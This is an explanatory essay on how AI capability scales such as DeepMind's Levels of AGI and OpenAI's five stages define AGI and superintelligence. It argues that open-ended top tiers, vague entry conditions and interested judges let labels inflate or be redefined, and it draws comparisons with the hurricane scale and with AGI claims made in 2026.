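# Why open-ended top tiers in AI capability scales invite inflation and redefinition

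## AI capability scales and their highest tiers

An AI capability scale sorts AI systems into ordered tiers by what they can do. The bottom tier usually holds ordinary software, and the top tier holds machines that outdo every human. Researchers use these scales to compare systems. Companies use them to report progress and to decide which safeguards a model needs, and forecasters try to predict when AI will reach the upper tiers.

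Two labels dominate the upper end of AI capability scales. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writers would accept these definitions but disagree about which people the AI has to match, on which tasks, and on how many of them. Companies have tied money, safety obligations and their reputations to the answers.

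### Where the two labels came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, about the arms races that new technology might set off. Gubrud used the term for systems that equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious or to work like a brain.

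The researchers who popularized the term "AGI" came up with it independently of Gubrud. Around 2002, as Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on human-level AI. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. (*Position: Levels of AGI*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, dates Legg and Goertzel's adoption of the term to 2001.) Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years after the title was settled. He had misgivings about all three words. His objection to "general" has held up best, because no real system will ever be totally general and generality therefore has to come in degrees.

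Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the term AGI caught on partly because it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. She also described how the definition stopped including physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. As robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

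OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition journalists still quote. Morris and colleagues see a strength in its focus on economic value, which one can try to measure. They also see two weaknesses. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once somebody puts it to work, so one that could do most jobs but was legally barred from them might never qualify. They would rather judge a system by what it could do, whether or not people have allowed it to.

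Superintelligence has a separate history. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1990s paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom's 2014 book, which made the idea famous, defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about, as quoted by TIME. The comparison shifted a little, from the best brains to humans in general, but both definitions set a lower bound for superintelligence and no upper bound.

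### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2023, wanted a series of levels instead of a single threshold. Their scale rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do to that standard. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

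| Level | Performance needed for entry | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | "Competent AGI": none yet |
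| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), the chess program Stockfish | ASI: none yet |

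The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, the scale compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system takes the rating it reaches on most tasks, so a chatbot can write short essays at Level 2 and still count as Level 1 overall. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 this way. Their September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the old examples, which is why the right-hand column looks dated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI.

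On this scale, every general system from Level 1 upward is some grade of AGI. Morris and colleagues use this to accommodate definitions that otherwise contradict one another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, which fits Level 1. Legg's description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Level 2. OpenAI's charter fits Level 4. So a person who says "AGI" without giving a level may mean anything from the ChatGPT of 2023 to a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most of what they do.

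The percentiles also make the table look more exact than it is. They specify performance on a given task, but Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that count toward generality or say how many of them a system must master to reach a level. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people have gaps too. They describe the properties of a good benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), including a way to add new tasks as systems improve, but do not propose one. Until such a benchmark exists, their method works best for showing that a system is not an AGI at some level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't.

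The reference group, meaning the people an AI is compared with, also shifts easily. Genewein and colleagues say that by AGI they mean the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, which they describe as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. But Morris and colleagues define that level, Level 2, as the median of *skilled* adults. The median adult worldwide cannot translate from Japanese at all, while the median person who knows both languages does it quite well. A poor machine translator therefore outperforms the median adult but not the median skilled adult. Legg co-wrote both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

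### What makes a top tier open-ended

Morris and colleagues based their scale on the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued in 2014. Those levels gave regulators and manufacturers a common vocabulary. The two scales look similar but measure different things.

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary of the standard, defines Level 5 as the system doing all of the driving, all of the time, in any conditions that a human driver could manage. SAE's later revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), states explicitly that the levels depend on who has which role. A driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 feature is running still has the driver's role but is neglecting it. The scale therefore measures how much of a fixed job has passed from the person to the car, and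 its maximum is the whole job. A car that drives more safely than any human is still at Level 5, and the scale loses little by not ranking it higher, because there is no more driving to hand over.

Cognitive performance has no such stopping point. Suppose a scale has n tiers, with entry thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. A system of ability x belongs to tier k when tₖ ≤ x < tₖ₊₁, so each tier's upper limit is the entry threshold of the tier above. The highest tier has no tier above it, so its only condition is x ≥ tₙ. This makes it an open-ended top tier, with an entry threshold but no upper limit. Level 5 on the DeepMind scale therefore includes the first general system to narrowly outperform the best humans and every more capable general system built afterwards.

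Intelligence does have a theoretical upper limit, but that limit doesn't help divide Level 5 into parts. Genewein and colleagues describe a measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approach its score.

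Whether a scale has an open top also depends on what its designers choose to measure. Morris and colleagues include a second scale in the same paper, for how much independence people give an AI system. It runs from "No AI" to a fully autonomous agent and has a fixed top, much as the driving levels do.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI built a ladder of another kind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024), published on 11 July of that year, revealed that the company had shown its staff five levels for tracking its progress and planned to share them with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) set out the list:

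1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. They described Level 2 as basic problem-solving at the level of someone with a doctorate but no tools, according to *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024).

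The DeepMind tiers measure degrees of skill, while OpenAI's describe kinds of activity, and it isn't obvious that these have to arrive in the order given. Many people work as agents without reasoning at doctoral level, for example. OpenAI's entry conditions are also loose. A search engine helps with invention, in a sense, and "an organisation" could be a corner shop or an army. Axios suspected that the companies might only be replacing one set of vague terms with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI.

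Goldman also noticed that neither AGI nor ASI appears on the list, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant to claim AGI at Level 4 or Level 5, or whether a Level 6 might follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to answering in a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, which PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. He called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said the levels were there to give "more specific grounding" than a yes-or-no question about AGI, adding that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". If he is right about how people use the term, it can mean anything from a chatbot to a program that replaces a company.

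### Describing, marking progress and triggering

Much of the confusion about tiers comes from asking one label to do several jobs.

The most modest use of a capability scale is to describe a system. SAE International calls its driving levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". Buyers and engineers can use them to learn what a car does, while others decide what consequences follow. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that developers state a model's mixture of levels in its model card, the document that accompanies a release.

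A tier can also mark progress, as OpenAI's five do. Forecasters need an event whose date they can predict, and reaching a tier is a convenient one. In the largest survey of AI researchers as of January 2025, more than 2,700 participants collectively estimated a 10% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on most tasks by 2027, TIME reported. The estimate is meaningful only if the participants had roughly the same tasks in mind.

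A tier can also trigger an obligation. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start helping another project if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Companies' safety frameworks tie safeguards to tiers in a comparable way; Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. The AGI tier also affected OpenAI's commercial terms with Microsoft. As Goldman described them in 2024, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been achieved.

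Morris and colleagues hope that a shared set of levels can be used to compare models, measure progress and give policymakers clear criteria, which is a lot to ask of one scale. A vague description of a model does limited harm, because readers can check the test results. If a marker of progress is vague, two forecasters who expect the same future can publish dates ten years apart. A vague policy trigger is more harmful still, because people who gain or lose when it is met have a reason to try to influence the wording. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation fitting every definition of AGI was "simply impossible".

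### Inflation and redefinition

Labels near the top of a scale go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Inflation occurs when people apply a label to systems that would not have earned it under its earlier or stricter meaning, even though the stated definition has not changed. Redefinition changes the stated conditions, which can make the label easier or harder to earn.

The PYMNTS headline of January 2025 is a small case of inflation. It used the words "Passes AGI Threshold" on the basis of a single result: OpenAI's new model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a pass mark of 85%. Altman had called the puzzles "a North Star toward AGI", which is a claim about direction, but the headline presented the pass mark of one test as the threshold of AGI. Nobody had shown that the model could do most economically valuable work, and the puzzles don't measure that.

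OpenAI has redefined AGI without announcing a change. Its 2018 charter refers to autonomy and to most economically valuable work. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, states the same mission but explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. A system that answered every question better than a person but needed close supervision might meet the second definition and fail the first. A system that did office work unsupervised but was not generally smarter than humans might do the reverse. It is hard to say whether the newer definition is stricter or looser, and the charter's wording stayed in use alongside it. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission without defining AGI, and referred to superintelligence when describing who might hold power in the future.

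Words inflate and change meaning everywhere, but an open-ended top tier may make this more likely because it gives the same name to systems that barely qualify and to far more capable ones. A company whose model has only just crossed the threshold can use a name that makes people think of much stronger systems. When the model turns out to be less capable than the name suggested, critics have no higher tier to point to, so they raise the threshold.

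But vague entry conditions could also explain the examples so far, and more simply. "Generally smarter than humans" would be hard to apply even if the tier had an upper limit. Or the problem may be the judges, who are often the companies that built the systems or that stand to keep or lose a contract over the verdict. AGI is an awkward case for the explanation that open-ended tiers cause the problem. On the DeepMind scale, Competent AGI has an upper limit because there are three tiers above it, yet people still have trouble with the term. The explanation fits better in everyday use, where people treat AGI as the last stage, with nothing defined beyond it.

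The three explanations predict different things. If the missing upper limit is the cause, labels with a tier above them should be more stable than labels without one, and adding a cap should help. If vague entry conditions are the cause, capped tiers with vague conditions should drift just as badly. If the cause is judges with a stake in the result, they should claim AGI early when a claim brings in money or prestige, and deny it when a claim would hurt them.

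## What a top tier without an upper limit fails to distinguish

Of the three possible causes of unstable labels, the missing upper limit is the easiest to examine on its own, because much of its effect follows from arithmetic.

### Why percentiles run out

To find an AI system's percentile, a tester gives the same task to the system and a reference group of people, then calculates the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that beats 900 people out of 1,000 is at the 90th percentile. A system that beats all 1,000 scores 100%, and so does every better system, because the percentage can't go any higher.

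Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI sets most of its thresholds at percentiles of skilled adults and reserves the top level for systems that outperform 100% of humans. That level has no upper limit, so two systems in it can differ by any amount, whereas the range within a lower level is limited. Suppose, for example, that skill at some task follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult height. Distance from the average is measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of it. The 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations above the average and the 99th is 2.3 above. The "Expert" level runs from the 90th to the 99th percentile, so two Expert systems can differ by at most about one standard deviation.

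The bar for "Superhuman" is the best person's score, which depends on how many people the tester samples. If scores are normally distributed and Φ(x) is the share of people who score below x, a group of n people should contain about n × (1 − Φ(x)) who score above x. Setting this number to one puts the best score at roughly 3.1 standard deviations above the average in a group of 1,000 and 4.8 in a group of a million. The best person exceeds this estimate about 63% of the time, so the typical best score is slightly higher.

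| People sampled | Average score of the best person (standard deviations above the mean) | Width of the tier just below, from the 99th percentile to the best person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 4.1 |

Suppose three AI systems have skill 5, 8 and 20 standard deviations above the human average. A tester who compares them with a sample of a million people will usually call all three superhuman. If the tester compares them with everyone alive, the system at 5 no longer qualifies, because about 2,300 people would outperform it. But even that comparison can't separate the system at 8 from the system at 20, though they are 12 standard deviations apart, about five times the distance between an average person and the 99th percentile.

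Real skills may not follow a bell curve, and where exceptional people are more common than the curve predicts, the best person's score will be higher. The figure of 20 standard deviations also depends on the curve for its unit, and ranks alone don't show how far apart two superhuman systems are. Some skills have a unit that continues past the best human (a chess rating can keep rising as long as there are opponents to beat), but most general abilities don't.

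Percentiles also fail to distinguish between systems on tasks that people cannot do. Morris and colleagues expect superhuman systems to have some abilities with no human counterpart, and give decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as possible examples. Everyone in the reference group would score zero on such tasks, so a system that correctly interpreted one bark in ten and a system that could hold a conversation with a dog would both outperform 100% of humans.

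### When every leading system has the same label

A label is informative only if different systems get different labels. In information theory, entropy measures how informative the labels are, in bits. It is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of systems with label k. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

If eight leading systems are spread across Levels 2 to 5, with two on each level, the entropy of the labels is 2 bits and 24 of the 28 possible pairs have different labels. If six of the systems are later at Level 5 and two are at Level 4, the entropy falls to 0.8 bits and only 12 pairs have different labels. Once all eight are at Level 5, the entropy is zero and no pairs have different labels, even if the systems have been growing further apart in capability the whole time.

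Any tier can become crowded. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put all the leading chatbots at Level 1, so the overall rating could not separate them either. Systems that improve eventually leave a tier with an upper limit, and the labels become informative again, but no improvement can take a system out of the top tier. Adding a Level 6 would give Level 5 an upper limit and leave Level 6 without one, so any finite list of tiers for an unlimited quantity only postpones the problem.

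How soon this matters depends on how far AI goes past the human range, and how fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but nobody knows how much ability each tenfold increase will add. They think AI may bring a series of transformations instead of one big change when AGI arrives. If they are right, a scale that stops at superintelligence will register the first system to get there and none of the later changes. They also describe measuring general intelligence beyond the human range with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem, so there is not yet a better measure to replace the label.

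### The theoretical upper end

An obvious repair would be to measure down from the theoretical maximum, which is the Legg–Hutter score of the idealised agent AIXI, instead of up from the best human. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen so far and chooses the next action.
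- μ is an environment, meaning anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
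- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

In one of their example environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

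The weights favor agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue does badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would get a higher Υ, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

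Hutter's AIXI agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward across all of them. A specialised program might beat AIXI at a particular task, but no agent has a higher weighted average reward across all the environments.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact Υ, because K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, is incomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

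Even a computable version would make an awkward upper limit, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter considered this minor because changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

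*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score, Υ, depends almost entirely on the environments at or below 100 bits. Two very advanced systems could therefore differ enormously on complicated problems and still get nearly the same score. An open-ended top tier has much the same fault, since it gives a single value to systems that differ greatly.

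Physics also sets limits, and Genewein and colleagues mention several, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. They concede that it is hard to determine from such limits whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible. A usable upper tier would have to specify which feats are possible.

Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. They defended the gap between definition and test by comparing intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They thought it better to define the idea in its strongest form, accept that tests will fall short, and keep improving the tests. This is a good argument against redefining AGI whenever a system passes a benchmark, but it helps less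 with drafting a contract or a safety rule, which needs a condition that somebody can check.

### Two bars for superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score only for orientation and set their bar for ASI by comparison with people. This bar is much higher than that of the 2023 scale, which compares a system only with individuals. The system has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. The paper gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. That comes to hundreds of thousands of working years, roughly the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

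A system that outperformed every living scientist but not the combined effort of a scientific field would be an ASI by the 2023 definition and fall well short by the 2026 one. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the difference and give a sensible reason for it: one AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing those with a single person would be odd. This is a redefinition, but it came before any general system had met the old definition, so no system lost the ASI label.

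The definition specifies 2010 technology because people can do more with better instruments, textbooks and software, so a bar set at "what humans can do" rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task, so nothing could ever count as superhuman. Limiting the imaginary experts to 2010 technology prevents this, because the definition assumes that they could not build an ASI with it in their ten years.

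Morris and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they considered how to design a benchmark, and they left open whether the human contestants should have tools, including AI tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is who the car would replace. But this baseline rises every time AI improves. A fixed baseline avoids that problem but becomes less and less relevant to the choice people face.

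Nobody can run the experiment that the 2026 definition describes, so evidence has to come from problems on which people have already spent great effort. Genewein and colleagues mention one example, an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on such questions for decades, with 2010 technology and better. A result like this suggests what meeting the standard on a single problem might look like, but the definition requires meeting it on virtually everything.

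The paper also considers and rejects a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no frozen date. Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. The bar could be much higher than the one the paper adopts, because people may still add something useful to very capable systems. The paper objects that the idea invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete. This is an objection to the name more than to the definition, which would still have no upper limit but has a practical advantage that the paper does not discuss. A tester could run the same system with and without human help and compare the results, without having to imagine the experts of 2010.

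Genewein and colleagues defend their rather coarse definitions of AGI and ASI on the grounds that intelligence, on the Legg–Hutter view, is a continuum, so exact thresholds matter less than keeping the two clearly far apart. They acknowledge that a system at expert level across the board, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, somewhere between their two definitions, but they don't name it because their paper doesn't need to. This defence is reasonable for a paper about possible routes from AGI to ASI. It doesn't work when reaching a threshold triggers something, such as a payment or a new safety duty, because people will argue about the cases in the middle.

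### What hurricanes show about an open top

The Saffir–Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale has had an open-ended top tier since the US National Hurricane Center introduced it in the early 1970s. Category 1 starts at sustained winds of 74 mph, and Category 5, the highest, starts at 157 mph. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) traces the missing limit to a belief at the time that the combined wind, flooding and storm surge of a Category 5 hurricane would flatten any structure, so a higher category seemed unnecessary. In 2010 the scale became a measure of wind alone, which weakened that reasoning.

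Wehner and Kossin tried out a Category 6 for winds above 192 mph. Of the 197 storms worldwide that reached Category 5 strength between 1980 and 2021, five would have qualified, all of them in 2013 or later. The strongest, Hurricane Patricia in 2015, had winds of 215 mph. The force of wind on a wall rises with the square of its speed, so Patricia's winds pushed almost twice as hard as those of a storm that barely reaches Category 5, though both storms get the same label.

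Wehner and Kossin wanted their paper to tell people that the risk from storms in the top category had grown. Many news reports treated it as a campaign for a new category, but the two wrote that they did not mean to propose a change to the scale. In Eos' *We've Already Seen Category 6 Hurricanes*, Wehner explained that the aim was to communicate the growing risk, not the danger of any one approaching storm.

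Critics replied that a finer label would not change what anyone should do. Michael Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, pointed out that Category 5 already stands for "catastrophic damage" from wind. Jeff Masters, a former government hurricane scientist, said in the Tampa Bay Times' *With climate change, is it time to consider a Category 6 hurricane?* (2024): "You're going to evacuate either way. Or you're foolish." The official damage descriptions support them, since Categories 4 and 5 already share the warning that most of the area will be uninhabitable for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *Is It Time to Classify Hurricanes as Category 6?* (2025).

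Capping a scale's top tier by adding another above it might even do harm, because it changes how people read all the lower tiers. Kim Wood, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Arizona, worried that a Category 6 for hurricanes would inflate the scale, so that deadly storms in the lower categories got even less attention than they do now. Other researchers similarly said in The Daily Beast's *Hurricane Milton Revives Debate About Need for a Cat 6 Storm Designation* that a Category 3 hurricane might look only half as bad next to a Category 6.

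There is some evidence on the other side. Allen (2018), reporting for NPR, quoted Tom Krall in the Virgin Islands, where most people do not evacuate even for a Category 5 storm. Krall thought people would behave differently if they knew something like Hurricane Irma was coming. For someone who plans to stay, the difference between 157 and 185 mph may determine whether the house is safe. But neither Irma nor Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, would have reached the Category 6 that Wehner and Kossin described. Both had winds of 185 mph, and no Atlantic hurricane on record has had sustained winds above 190 mph. The idea has persisted anyway, and a year after Melissa the Jamaica Observer ran a story by Osbourne (2026) headlined *Create Category 6*.

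A new hurricane warning scale helped people understand the risks and make better-informed decisions about evacuation, according to a study reported in WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026). The scale has room for a Category 6, but it also covers hazards besides wind, which may well be the more important change. The Los Angeles Times' *You’re gonna need a bigger number* (2024) reported that Brennan told a public meeting that wind caused less than 15% of 455 direct hurricane deaths in the United States from 2013 to 2023, excluding Hurricane Maria. Storm surges, floods and rip tides caused the rest. A scale that measures the wrong thing can mislead people at every level, whether or not the top is open. Hurricane Katrina, for example, killed more than 1,800 people after making landfall as a Category 3.

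Category 5 on the hurricane scale has had no upper limit for fifty years. This has led to repeated calls for another tier, but weather agencies have not started giving the label to 140 mph storms. The entry condition is a wind speed that instruments can estimate, and forecasters gain nothing from assigning a higher category. Wind speed records do contain errors, and Wehner and Kossin had to allow for a large upward bias in Pacific measurements from before 1973, but scientists could find and correct it. One scale is weak evidence, but it suggests that an open top does not inflate labels without another factor, such as a vague entry condition or a judge who gains from a higher rating.

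More generally, the critics' argument applies when the right response to a storm, or an AI system, changes at some strength above the top tier's threshold. People who go by the label alone will then treat everything above that point as if it were below it, and the harm depends on how serious that mistake is. If the right response is the same throughout the top tier, dividing the tier changes no decision, and leaving it open does little harm. An engineer deciding how strong to make a roof needs to know how far above the threshold a storm could be, and Krall's neighbours may need to know too, but a family under orders to leave the coast does not.

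For AI, the right response probably does change inside the top tier. When a general system only narrowly outperforms the best specialists, those specialists can still check much of its work. But Genewein and colleagues list as an open research problem how people could steer very large groups of AI agents that work at vastly superhuman speed and produce more than humans could ever read. Both cases would be Level 5 on the 2023 scale, but reading the output is a workable safeguard only in the first. An engineer who finds "Category 5" too coarse can look up the wind speed, but nobody yet has an equivalent number for a general system beyond the human range.

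## How systems come to be called AGI or superintelligence on looser tests

There is no agreed score for general ability, so anyone who claims that a system has reached AGI has to decide what to measure. The claimant picks the tasks, decides how many of them count as "most", chooses the people to compare the system with, and sets the test conditions, such as which tools the system can use. No institution has the authority to say which systems are AGI, so nobody can overrule the claim.

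Each of these decisions may be reasonable, but claimants can make them after seeing the results and don't have to disclose them.

### One set of results, fifteen verdicts

Suppose a company tests a system on ten tasks. Five involve only reading and writing text, such as drafting a contract. The other five demand more, such as learning an unfamiliar program or remembering a client's wishes for several months. The figures below are invented, and only the rules for judging the system change from row to row.

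| Tasks counted | People compared with | Set-up | Tasks passed | "Most" = more than half | "Most" = at least 80% | Every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Median adult | Standard | 9 of 10 | AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| All ten | Median skilled adult | Company's own tools | 8 of 10 | AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| All ten | Median skilled adult | Standard | 6 of 10 | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Five text tasks | Median skilled adult | Standard | 5 of 5 | AGI | AGI | AGI |
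| All ten | Top 10% of skilled adults | Company's own tools | 4 of 10 | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |

Eight of the fifteen verdicts are AGI. The company's own tools raise the score against skilled adults from six tasks to eight. This changes the verdict if "most" means 80%, but not if it means more than half. Dropping the five awkward tasks has the largest effect, because a system that fails four tasks in ten then gets a perfect score.

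OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming "humans" at "most economically valuable work", which leaves all four choices largely open. A company could announce AGI based on any of the eight favourable verdicts without clearly contradicting the charter.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", and several news outlets put the phrase in their headlines.

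Brockman was more hesitant in the rest of the briefing. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account from the technology site The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman had also discussed AGI before the launch with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who published the conversation as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). In a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 (Bu Shuqing) reported Brockman's view that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. This expresses uncertainty honestly, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because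 if Astra falls short, the next model may still qualify.

OpenAI could have used the written definition in its charter, which refers to economically valuable work. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents Brockman's remark alongside that wording. OpenAI also has a relevant test, GDPval, which compares models with professionals on realistic work tasks. But according to EconoTimes' October 2026 report on Astra's test scores, the company reported no GDPval result for the model, so readers could not tell whether it met OpenAI's own standard.

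Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less hesitant. Three days after the launch he declared that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, connected the statement to Nvidia's part in the work, noting that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On an earnings call in August, he called AGI a senseless milestone and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks, which leaves out the generality that distinguishes AGI from a narrow system such as a chess program.

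A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". Governments had no say over the AGI label either. Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that even for the model's release, the US review Brockman cited was voluntary and the European Union had no check beforehand.

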